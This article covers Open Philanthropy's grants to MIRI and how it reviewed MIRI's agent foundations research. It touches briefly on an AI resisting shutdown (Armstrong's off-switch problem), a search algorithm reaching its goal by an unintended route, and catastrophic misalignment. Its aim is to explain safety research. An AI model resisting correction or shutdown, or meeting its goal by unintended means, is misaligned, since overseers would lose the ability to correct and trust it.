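# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other AI safety theory groups

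## The funder, the institute and the research in question

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an organisation in San Francisco that advises wealthy donors and recommends grants for them to make. Between August 2016 and February 2020 it recommended four general support grants, totalling $14,606,250, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI works on AI safety, research that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Up to 2016 most of its research was mathematical, and it ran few experiments on working systems.

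When it announced the first grant, Open Philanthropy said it doubted the value of that mathematics. It still increased its support, from $500,000 in 2016 to $7.7 million in 2020, and also funded theoretical and conceptual work elsewhere. The grants raise a problem that any funder of basic research eventually faces, which is how to support work that very few people are qualified to judge.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

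Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, between its first and second grants to MIRI. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of that money came from Good Ventures.

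Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, a year of rapid growth in its grantmaking. *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, by Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, reports over $100 million in recommended grants for 2016, up from less than $20 million for 2015. About $11 million of the 2016 total went to reducing risks from advanced AI. MIRI received $500,000, under 5 percent of that amount. The largest grant was $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

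The word "recommended" has a legal meaning here, because Open Philanthropy generally does not pay grants itself. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner, who managed the process in 2016, described the internal steps at that time. A grant investigator, usually the program officer for the field, first found out how much money an organisation wanted, what different amounts would achieve, who else might fund it and what could go wrong. The investigator then needed permission to express "strong interest", so that nobody spent weeks on a proposal that senior staff would reject. Senior staff had to sign off after the details were settled. Karnofsky added that in 2016 he and Tuna approved every recommendation.

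Approval at that point is conditional. Open Philanthropy sends a formal recommendation to an outside funding partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does the legal checks, decides and pays. Open Philanthropy's *What “Open” means to us* reports that partners agreed to over 99.5 percent of more than 3,500 formal recommendations, and that most of the exceptions were cancellations requested by the grantee. Open Philanthropy therefore made the real decisions about MIRI. For the 2019 and 2020 grants, it named a committee as the investigator instead of a single staff member.

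Toner also explained why the public record of these grants is uneven. Open Philanthropy wrote and published its own summary of each grant, including the reasons for it and the risks, and did not ask applicants for long proposals. In March 2017 Toner added that staff no longer wrote in detail about every grant, though they were more likely to do so for large or controversial ones. Open Philanthropy published a long justification for the first MIRI grant but only a few sentences about the 2020 grant, which was fifteen times as large.

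### General support and the half-of-budget preference

General support funds an organisation as a whole, and its managers may spend the money as they see fit, whereas a project grant pays for one named activity. MIRI expected to spend most of its 2017 grant on the salaries of researchers, engineers and support staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), but general support does not tie the money to a particular line of research. It is therefore hard to infer from such a grant what the funder thinks of the research. The funder may admire it, or may value the people and expect them to do something useful that nobody has yet specified.

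Open Philanthropy usually preferred to provide no more than half of an organisation's funding, so the size of the organisation's budget also mattered. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, which announced the 2017 grant, quotes in a note the funder's explanation from March of that year that an organisation too dependent on one donor has "fragile" finances, since a single change of mind could close it. MIRI added that the ceiling helps funders coordinate and protects the independence of the organisations they support. In Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, staff wrote that a reputation for closing every funding gap would give other donors an incentive to avoid the same causes, since they could expect a much richer donor to cover any shortfall.

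The 2017 grant shows how the preference worked. MIRI gave Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The grant of $1.25 million a year was half of that estimate, which puts the estimate at $2.5 million, and it was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy would consider giving more if MIRI could use it well, but only if other supporters gave enough to keep its share at or below half.

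Open Philanthropy preferred to keep its share of a grantee's budget under a ceiling, but it could make exceptions. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant, together with the remaining payment from 2019, would cover roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The first grant had been far below the ceiling, at about a quarter of the $1.8 to $2 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2016. The size of a grant depended on at least Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI and MIRI's planned spending, so a larger grant does not by itself show a higher opinion.

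### MIRI in 2016

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission was to "help humanity prepare for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence". For years it did little technical research. In its 2016 account of the first grant, Open Philanthropy said the early institute had mainly worked to articulate the problem by writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute took its present name and made technical research its main activity.

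MIRI then pursued a programme called agent foundations. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. The programme studies the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and reason about itself. In May 2016, three months before the first grant, MIRI announced a second agenda alongside it, on designing safe systems descended from the machine-learning methods already in use.

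MIRI was a small organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than its income, and held about $2.5 million in reserve. Nate Soares, its executive director, told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers, with four to eight more in support.

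MIRI was also outside mainstream academia, and its questions often fitted no existing subfield of computer science. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and it considered MIRI part of that movement. MIRI had a shorter record of peer review than a university laboratory would, fewer competing groups knew its work, and Open Philanthropy found few people with the background to assess it.

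### Theory, experiment and the four topics

Experimental AI safety research takes a trained system, changes something about it or its surroundings, and measures what happens. More theoretical research starts from the abstract problem and mainly produces definitions, proofs, models or arguments. The line between them is not sharp, and research about machine learning can be theoretical too, but agent foundations is well on the theoretical side.

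Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the case for working this way in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to make sure the agent lets its programmers correct their mistakes. They argued that testing alone cannot settle these questions. In one experiment they cite, a search algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant would never have revealed that solution. A system more capable than its designers might find many such unexpected solutions once it left the test setting, with far worse results.

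Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal understanding of what problem a system is supposed to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. The second has to wait until the system exists, but they held that the first is theory people can do in advance. They used chess as an analogy. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No machine can build the whole tree, but without the idea it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut works. They conceded that in many fields application has come before theory, and claimed only that where mistakes can kill people, certain insights should come before application.

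In 2016, Open Philanthropy leaned toward the opposite view. Its staff had what they called an intuition that safety research was likely to be most effective when closely coupled with cutting-edge machine learning. The disagreement is largely about what dangerous AI will look like. If it develops from present methods, experiments on today's systems are directly relevant, and a theory of ideal agents may never apply to it. If it differs greatly from today's systems, or behaves differently once it becomes very capable, those experiments may give false reassurance.

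Theory is also harder for a funder to evaluate than experiments. Another group can repeat an experiment, and a mathematician can check a proof, but a correct proof may still rest on a definition that captures nothing important for safety. Judging the definition takes someone who understands both the mathematics and the risk.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the part of agent foundations called highly reliable agent design (HRAD). HRAD is the search for complete and principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making, and it covers four topics.

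Epistemology here concerns how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it, which Soares and Fallenstein covered under the heading of realistic world-models. In Ray Solomonoff's standard model of 1964, the agent is separate from its environment, which supplies one bit at each turn, and the agent predicts the next bit. But a real machine is physically part of the environment it is trying to predict.

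Decision theory is the study of what procedure an ideal agent should use to make choices. A computer program's choice follows from its code, so to compare its options it must work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take. It is unclear how to define what would happen in that case.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that would take too much computation to work out. One example is the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is 7. The definition of pi fixes the digit, but no computer could calculate it by any known method. Before computing anything, a sensible person would give the claim a probability of 1/10. Standard probability theory does not allow that answer. If the known facts K logically imply a statement S, the theory requires P(S | K) = 1, and if they imply that S is false, it requires 0. An ideal reasoner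 who knows the definition of pi must therefore already be certain about every digit. A theory of logical uncertainty would specify which probabilities a reasoner with limited computing time should use and how to revise them as the computation proceeds. It would also have to keep the probabilities of related claims consistent, so that those of the ten possible digits add up to 1 while the true digit is still unknown. MIRI's 2016 method, logical induction, addresses this problem.

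Vingean reflection concerns how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself. If a system could work out in advance every decision a better successor would make, it would already be as capable as the successor. It can't, so it needs some general reason to trust the successor it designs.

### The grants to MIRI

The table lists every grant to MIRI that Open Philanthropy is known to have recommended. The 2019 entry comes from Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), and the retraining project entry comes from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018).

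| Award date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Sized as one year's support | General support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | General support |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | AI safety retraining project |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | General support, including an addition in November 2019 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | General support |
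| **General support only** | **$14,606,250** | | |
| **All grants** | **$14,756,250** | | |

The 2018 money was a project grant. MIRI planned to use it to provide three to six months of stipends and guidance to programmers and other technical people who wanted to move into AI safety.

The grant periods overlap, so dividing each grant by the number of years it covers does not give MIRI's income from Open Philanthropy in any one year. The 2019 grant supplemented the 2017 grant while the 2017 grant was still running. Open Philanthropy did not state how much it added to the 2019 grant that November, but MIRI put the second half of the 2019 grant at about $1.06 million. If the two halves were equal, the original award was about $2.1 million and the addition was roughly $500,000.

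Good Ventures paid for only part of the 2020 grant. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6,243,750, which is $1,460,000 less than the full amount. MIRI first attributed the difference to a new partnership between Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. It later added that Open Philanthropy had decided against the partnership and that other funders had supplied the money, so the size of the grant did not change.

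Open Philanthropy also sent money through MIRI to AI Impacts, a project on strategic questions about advanced AI. It gave $100,000 over two years in June 2018, and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* (2020) records a further $50,000 by the same route in November 2020. These grants were not support for MIRI itself, and neither is in the table.

The February 2020 grant appears to be the last to MIRI itself. In 2025, Open Philanthropy listed the 2017, 2018 and 2020 MIRI grants as related items on its page for the 2019 grant, but no later ones, though the list may be incomplete.

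## The 2016 technical review and the $500,000 grant

Karnofsky published a critique of MIRI in 2012, and he and MIRI's staff debated its strategy in public over the next two years. In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to settle the narrower question of whether MIRI's mathematics was any good and whether it would make advanced AI safer. Two program officers did most of the work. Nick Beckstead, responsible for scientific research, was the primary investigator and also asked MIRI about its management, staffing and budget. Daniel Dewey, responsible for risks from AI, concentrated on the research. The published judgments were mainly theirs and Karnofsky's.

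### The papers and the reviewers

MIRI submitted five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All five were HRAD research. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflective reasoning, in which a computer system reasons about computations similar or identical to its own.

The paper on reflection was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* (2015) was an unfinished draft. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues wrote *Inductive Coherence* (2016) and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016). The fifth item was logical induction, which MIRI presented in person and had not yet written up.

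Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of papers that leaned towards newer staff. It was considering a grant to pay for more researchers, so it wanted to know what one additional researcher was likely to contribute. It also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, because older papers might have included collaborations with Paul Christiano, who was by then one of its technical advisors.

Two of the four technical advisors reviewed each of the written works. The advisors were Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; Christopher Olah of Google Brain; and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant that all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper is about accidents in machine-learning systems, a subject much closer to existing technology than anything in agent foundations.

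Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It said that two reviewers evaluated each of the three papers on logical uncertainty, and that only one evaluated the Fallenstein and Kumar paper because few people had the background for it. That adds up to seven reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference. No outside reviewer evaluated logical induction, which MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard the presentation and wrote their own reviews.

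The outside reviewers and the technical advisors had different questions to answer, which Beckstead set out in an email that Soares (2016) reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The outside reviewers would judge how reasonable the arguments were, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Beckstead did not ask them about AI risk. The technical advisors would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, regardless of whether that agenda was good, and then how much additional results of the same sort would help with AI risk.

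Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the outcome before anyone had seen a review, and invited it to say if it thought the exercise was a waste of time. The table gives Soares's forecasts for the outside reviewers. He warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

| Work | Subject | Outside reviewers | Soares's forecast: bad / "meh" / good |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Reflective reasoning | 1 | 25% / 65% / 10% |
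| *Optimal Predictors* | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 40% / 35% / 25% |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 20% / 60% / 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 35% / 57% / 8% |
| Logical induction | Logical uncertainty | None | No forecast |

Separately from the reviews, Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety, and had many conversations with MIRI staff in the process. Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the technical advisors then met for a full day to compare their impressions.

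Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the three completed papers, five from outside reviewers and four from technical advisors. One of the four advisors did not give permission to publish. The reviews of Kosoy's draft, which Open Philanthropy described as very mixed, remained private.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

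Fallenstein and Kumar worked on a problem about software that rewrites itself. Such a program might have to prove that a new version is safe before installing it, and the new version would have to do the same for its successor. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A program using such a system therefore cannot prove that everything its successor proves in the same system is true.

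Fallenstein and Kumar embedded a copy of HOL, a proof-checking program based on higher-order logic, inside itself. They then assumed the existence of a number of nested "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets. If someone can prove a statement in the embedded copy by assuming n of these sets, the statement is true in the outer system as long as n + 1 of them exist. Each generation of the software can therefore trust a successor that makes a slightly weaker assumption, and the builder can choose any finite number of generations. They also wrote software that proves the necessary theorems automatically.

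The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and believed it was the first demonstration of such a tower in a general-purpose proof checker. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that one of them could finish it in well under a year. The reviewer's main criticism was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any self-updating program. They also seemed not to have built the component for checking proofs inside the embedded logic, which any such program would need.

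Both technical advisors who reviewed the paper doubted that the problem would arise in practice. One expected future systems to judge their own reliability much as people do, from evidence, without formal proofs. This advisor still thought that anyone who considered the question settled had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument, and rated the work about as promising as other AI safety proposals. The other advisor thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than most safety research. This advisor wrote that advanced systems would probably rely on rules of thumb, and that if they were theorem provers, there were easier ways around Gödel's obstacle.

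Soares replied that MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for describing what a program will do, not because it intended to build AI out of theorem provers. He wanted to encourage specialists in software verification to develop tools for systems that change over time. He added that rules of thumb would not remove the difficulty, because a rule that approximates an unworkable method will probably not work well either. MIRI had tried one of the suggested ways around the obstacle, improving a system one module at a time, and found that it did not help.

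### The two papers on logical uncertainty

*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm M that gives a mathematical statement φ the probability M(n, φ) after n stages. As n grows, M(n, φ) approaches a limit P(φ), and these limits obey the ordinary rules of probability. For example, a contradiction gets probability 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true is the sum of their probabilities.

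Many algorithms could satisfy that requirement after behaving absurdly for a very long time. Inductive coherence therefore adds conditions on the intermediate stages. One of them concerns a sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, in which each implies the next. The values M(n, φₙ) must also converge, even though the algorithm is considering a different statement at every stage.

One outside reviewer saw no reason why a real decision-maker should care about such sequences. The algorithm's running time was doubly exponential in n, and the reviewer suspected that no general method could tell how far an early estimate was from its final value. These are serious faults in a theory meant to help reasoners with limited computing time. The same reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but, after glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, thought the researchers clever but lacking in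 "computer science sensibilities". The second outside reviewer was not very impressed either, and wanted to see a natural example in which this algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms did not.

The technical advisor objected on safety grounds that a system could satisfy inductive coherence and still assign certainty to something it has not proved, provided that more computation would eventually correct it. Overlooking a pattern, by contrast, may be safe if the system's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The advisor preferred research such as double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common way of training a system through rewards, tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and double Q-learning corrects that bias in systems people actually use.

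Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness, but he did not accept the complaint about running time. MIRI was starting from Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run, so even an extremely slow algorithm was an advance. He also thought research like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but the machine-learning community was already well placed to do it, and he expected MIRI to make more difference on problems that others would neglect.

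*Asymptotic Convergence* approaches the same subject through forecasting. At each step t, a forecaster makes a prediction yₜ about an outcome xₜ and incurs a loss L(xₜ, yₜ), but learns the outcome only after a delay. The delays represent computations that take longer and longer to finish. Researchers usually judge a forecaster by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best available expert:

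Regret after T steps = Σ L(xₜ, yₜ) − min over experts f of Σ L(xₜ, fₜ)

A good method makes the average regret per step shrink towards zero. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee this if the delays can grow without limit. An outside reviewer gave the example of a forecaster who must wait exp(n) steps for the nth result. After T steps, the forecaster has seen only about log T results, too few to tell which expert to trust.

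They then made the problem easier by assuming that one of the experts always makes the best predictions possible given what anyone has observed, and by restricting the kind of loss function. Under those assumptions, their algorithm, EvOp, eventually does as well as that expert.

This paper had the worst reception of the three. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, though they seemed fixable, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. The same reviewer found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power while studying a problem that exists only because computing power is limited. The other outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The technical advisor had a more fundamental criticism, which was that the paper's assumption of an optimal expert presumes that whatever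 predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well, when the hard part of logical uncertainty is determining whether that is true.

Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI's Jessica Taylor published clarifications that filled the gaps. Before the reviews, Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, so his forecast was partly wrong. He agreed with almost everything in the second outside review. He defended MIRI on one technical point. The first reviewer had asked why MIRI had ignored the standard method, which weights each expert by its past record. Soares answered that this method fails on an example in the paper, in which a fair coin determines a long run of identical outcomes. After a run of heads, the method wrongly predicts heads with near certainty.

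Soares's main defence was that neither paper was very interesting alone. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relationships between statements, and the method in *Asymptotic Convergence* respects observed patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of each digit in pi. A good reasoner needs both abilities, and MIRI had discovered that the obvious ways to achieve them were incompatible, so Soares had counted the two papers as one result. MIRI said the papers had led directly to logical induction, so it was more confident than the reviewers that they were steps in the right direction.

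Open Philanthropy had separate people review the papers, which made that connection easy to miss. The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* noticed it in a MIRI blog post and called it perhaps more interesting than the paper, but did not become optimistic about it.

### What Open Philanthropy concluded

Open Philanthropy's two main conclusions were that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agent foundations agenda and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy would consider funding. It said it was not confident that it fully understood the research. It held the second conclusion especially tentatively because some of its advisors thought that versions of the agenda could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them effectively.

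The advisors generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to reducing the risk. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to reach. They strongly agreed that this work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

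Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of the research as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors considered "unsupervised" important because a supervised student would get much more done in that time. The comparison covers only five items, which MIRI had put forward as particularly noteworthy, though some were chosen because newer staff had written them.

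Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisors about MIRI's work. He had also thought about the relevant topics the longest, and Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem. His past collaboration with MIRI is another possible explanation. But he was optimistic only relative to the other advisors, and one of those who doubted the importance of logical reflection cited one of his essays in support.

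MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the negative reviews are weak evidence of poor progress, because good progress would probably have received them too. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but said it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers.

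Before the review, Open Philanthropy had seen part of an email in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave a reason to expect this. He thought useful progress in AI safety mostly consisted of stating a problem clearly enough for others to see that it was unsolved. His example was the problem of building an AI that does not try to prevent people from switching it off. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal had failed completely, but Yudkowsky still considered it a large conceptual advance because it showed later researchers where the difficulty lay. He expected methods that would eventually work to have very simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He thought an impressive, difficult proof was more likely to mean that MIRI was still confused.

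This defence works better against some of the criticisms than others. A specialist in online learning can judge how hard a theorem is without knowing why MIRI wanted it, but Soares and Yudkowsky denied that difficulty was the right measure, and neither claimed that the theorems were hard. Several reviewers had also asked whether the definitions captured the problem that supposedly motivated them, and Yudkowsky's standard makes that question more important. Outsiders could apparently be impressed, too, since Fallenstein and Kumar's paper received a good outside review even though Soares had given it only a 10 percent chance of one.

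Soares agreed with the advisors that, by default, nobody would have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He thought the underlying disagreement was that he was much more pessimistic than they were about making such systems safe without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of system came first. If he was right, the decision depended on forecasts about AI that no review of individual papers could test.

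The choice of papers was also disputed. MIRI had offered a solution to the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns agents that learn to predict one another. Each agent must initially give some probability to the strategy the other is actually using, and it is hard to find a broad class of strategies for which this is possible. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had published the result at a leading AI conference. Soares thought it would impress reviewers more than the paper on HOL or Kosoy's draft, and put the chance of a good outside review at 40 percent or higher. Open Philanthropy left it out and did not publish a reason. Christiano had co-written an earlier paper on the main tool behind the result, so Open Philanthropy's wish to avoid his collaborations may explain the omission, but that is an inference.

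Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI within the effective altruism community, drew a harsher conclusion than Open Philanthropy had. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was somewhat unfair because of how the papers had been selected, and he could accept an unusual research direction for the sake of variety. He was more worried by the low opinion of the work's quality. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda, so Lewis found it hard to imagine a more sympathetic hearing. If even they remained unconvinced, he argued, the most likely explanation was that MIRI was on the wrong track or not doing much good research. He bet $1,000 that the next review would not be more favourable.

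Soares answered that much of the trouble came from miscommunication, some of it his own fault. MIRI had chosen the results it considered most important, without considering which would most impress outsiders. He had also explained the agenda to Dewey badly until late in the process. Miscommunication may explain some of the advisors' doubts about relevance, but it is a weaker answer to Lewis's complaint that, after years of work, MIRI had few results that specialists admired.

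### How the grant came to $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI anywhere from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The largest grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers and stop prioritizing fundraising, and Open Philanthropy would probably have committed to it for two years. It rejected that option mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations. In its summary a year later, it added that it had found the technical quality of MIRI's output difficult to evaluate.

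Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 as the amount it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It wanted to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all of MIRI's funding needs. The sum was similar to what it expected to give stronger academic researchers in the field, though not the very strongest. Open Philanthropy added that it did not consider MIRI's research alone to be worth as much as theirs, and that the rest of the value came from other things MIRI did.

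Open Philanthropy's first reason for making a grant at all was that it might have misjudged MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. If the research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, since conventional funders were unlikely to provide it. This argument could apply to almost any obscure research group, but Open Philanthropy thought it was especially strong for MIRI because it considered AI risk an outstanding cause that very few people worked on full-time.

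Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to increase the number of technical people thinking carefully about AI safety. It did not think MIRI generally drew them away from places where they would do more good, such as leading AI laboratories. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about how hard it would be to make AI safe. Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches might fail, which is a reason to fund MIRI even if its agent foundations research never succeeds.

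MIRI might also improve, since its research programme was still young and most of its researchers were recent hires. Its new machine-learning agenda had produced too little for a thorough review. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its earlier work, but Open Philanthropy wanted to see the written version before deciding.

Other reasons for the grant concerned MIRI's past work. MIRI had been writing in depth since at least 2001 about the value alignment problem, which is how to give AI systems goals that match human values. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it should receive some money in recognition of this. MIRI had also helped other researchers get started and had given substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, both of which Open Philanthropy funded. Open Philanthropy inferred from this record that MIRI might well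 do good again in ways that were hard to foresee.

Open Philanthropy also had more practical reasons for the grant. MIRI shared its values, worked only on this cause and could use more money immediately. MIRI's senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review. GiveWell sometimes made "participation grants" to charities that took part in its evaluations, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had done several times as much work as those charities usually did. It also expected to ask for more of MIRI's time in future. It said that this time commitment alone would not have justified the full $500,000, but did not say how much it would have justified.

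Open Philanthropy's most important reservation concerned technical research, MIRI's central activity. It remained unconvinced of the research's value after a great effort to understand the case for it. It was not sure that the machine-learning agenda would be better, since MIRI would have less of an advantage in work that overlapped with mainstream research. MIRI had little contact with academia, and Taylor, a recent hire, was the only staff member with much practical experience of machine learning.

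Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way, which had led many mainstream AI researchers to dismiss the alignment problem or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It mentioned instances of unprofessional behaviour that carried similar risks, and expected there could be more harm of this kind. MIRI's early advocacy therefore counted in favour of the grant because it had drawn attention to the problem, and against the grant because Open Philanthropy thought it had put off some of the people best able to work on the problem.

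### Renewal and the 2016 fundraiser

Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant after one year. It thought its main questions would take longer than that to answer, and that regular support would help MIRI plan. It intended to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To continue then, it would probably need to see at least one of these:

- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that the research was relevant
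- impressive results from the machine-learning agenda
- new positive impact of some other kind

The last condition was very broad. Elsewhere in the same account, Open Philanthropy was stricter, saying it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable. It did not say which statement would take priority if MIRI did useful things but its research remained unconvincing.

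In its announcement, MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. It also called the grant its largest to date and hoped to double its research team again if other donors kept giving at the previous year's level. At first, they gave less. MIRI opened its annual fundraiser ten days after announcing the grant, with a basic target of $750,000. Four days before the close, it had raised about $384,000. Soares estimated that this was roughly 35 to 60 percent of what he would have expected based on past fundraisers.

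Donations picked up in the last days, and MIRI (2016) reported a final total of $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the target. MIRI's *November 2016 Newsletter* (2016) warned that it needed to close the gap within a month to go ahead with its 2017 plans. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) put its revenue for the year at $1.23 million without the grant and $1.73 million with it, still not enough to cover its 2016 expenses. During the review, MIRI had expected $1.6 to $2 million without any money from Open Philanthropy.

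The timing suggests that the grant may have discouraged other donors. Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fill whole funding gaps partly because of this risk. Soares said he would be concerned if donors expected Open Philanthropy to take over MIRI's funding, or if they read the grant as a signal to give less. He offered these as only two of many possibilities. Lewis thought the critical review might have made supporters less enthusiastic.

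MIRI had also replaced its usual summer and winter fundraising drives that year with a single one in the autumn. Its early data weakly suggested that many people who normally gave in winter were waiting to do so. Donors made up the missing $160,000 in November and December, which fits that explanation, but MIRI still described itself as fairly short of funds.

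## Daniel Dewey's 2017 assessment of MIRI's theory work, and the replies

When Open Philanthropy announced the first grant, it said it hoped to write more about MIRI's research. Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, did so in mid-2017, a few months before the second grant. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey 2017), he estimated how likely this work (HRAD) was to make advanced AI safer and considered how much of it Open Philanthropy should support.

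Dewey posted the assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum as his own view. Colleagues, technical advisors and MIRI staff had read a draft, and many of them disagreed with parts of it. He chose not to revise it heavily, because more private comment would have kept everyone else out of the discussion. He thought it very likely that he had misjudged some of the evidence already available, but he did not know where.

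### The case for HRAD

As Dewey understood them, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that AI was very likely to cause a catastrophe unless researchers made significant progress on many HRAD problems. They allowed that another approach might make HRAD unnecessary, but they knew of none. Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp reason for this belief. He and his colleagues had tried to write down detailed arguments, but the drafts did not seem to capture MIRI's views and did not persuade the staff. He fell back on a simpler case, in wording that was his and Karnofsky's:

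1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and in many plausible cases nobody will be able to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to leave it catastrophically misaligned, which means that it pursues goals its designers did not intend.
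4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe. They should first gain a deep understanding of what they are doing, starting with that description.

This case is based on the idea that fundamental understanding protects against problems nobody has foreseen, so it does not depend on any particular way AI might fail. Dewey compared HRAD to basic science, in which people such as Maxwell, Einstein and Turing started from confusion and found important truths that would have been hard to predict. Such theory can also help engineers state guarantees about a system and design better tests.

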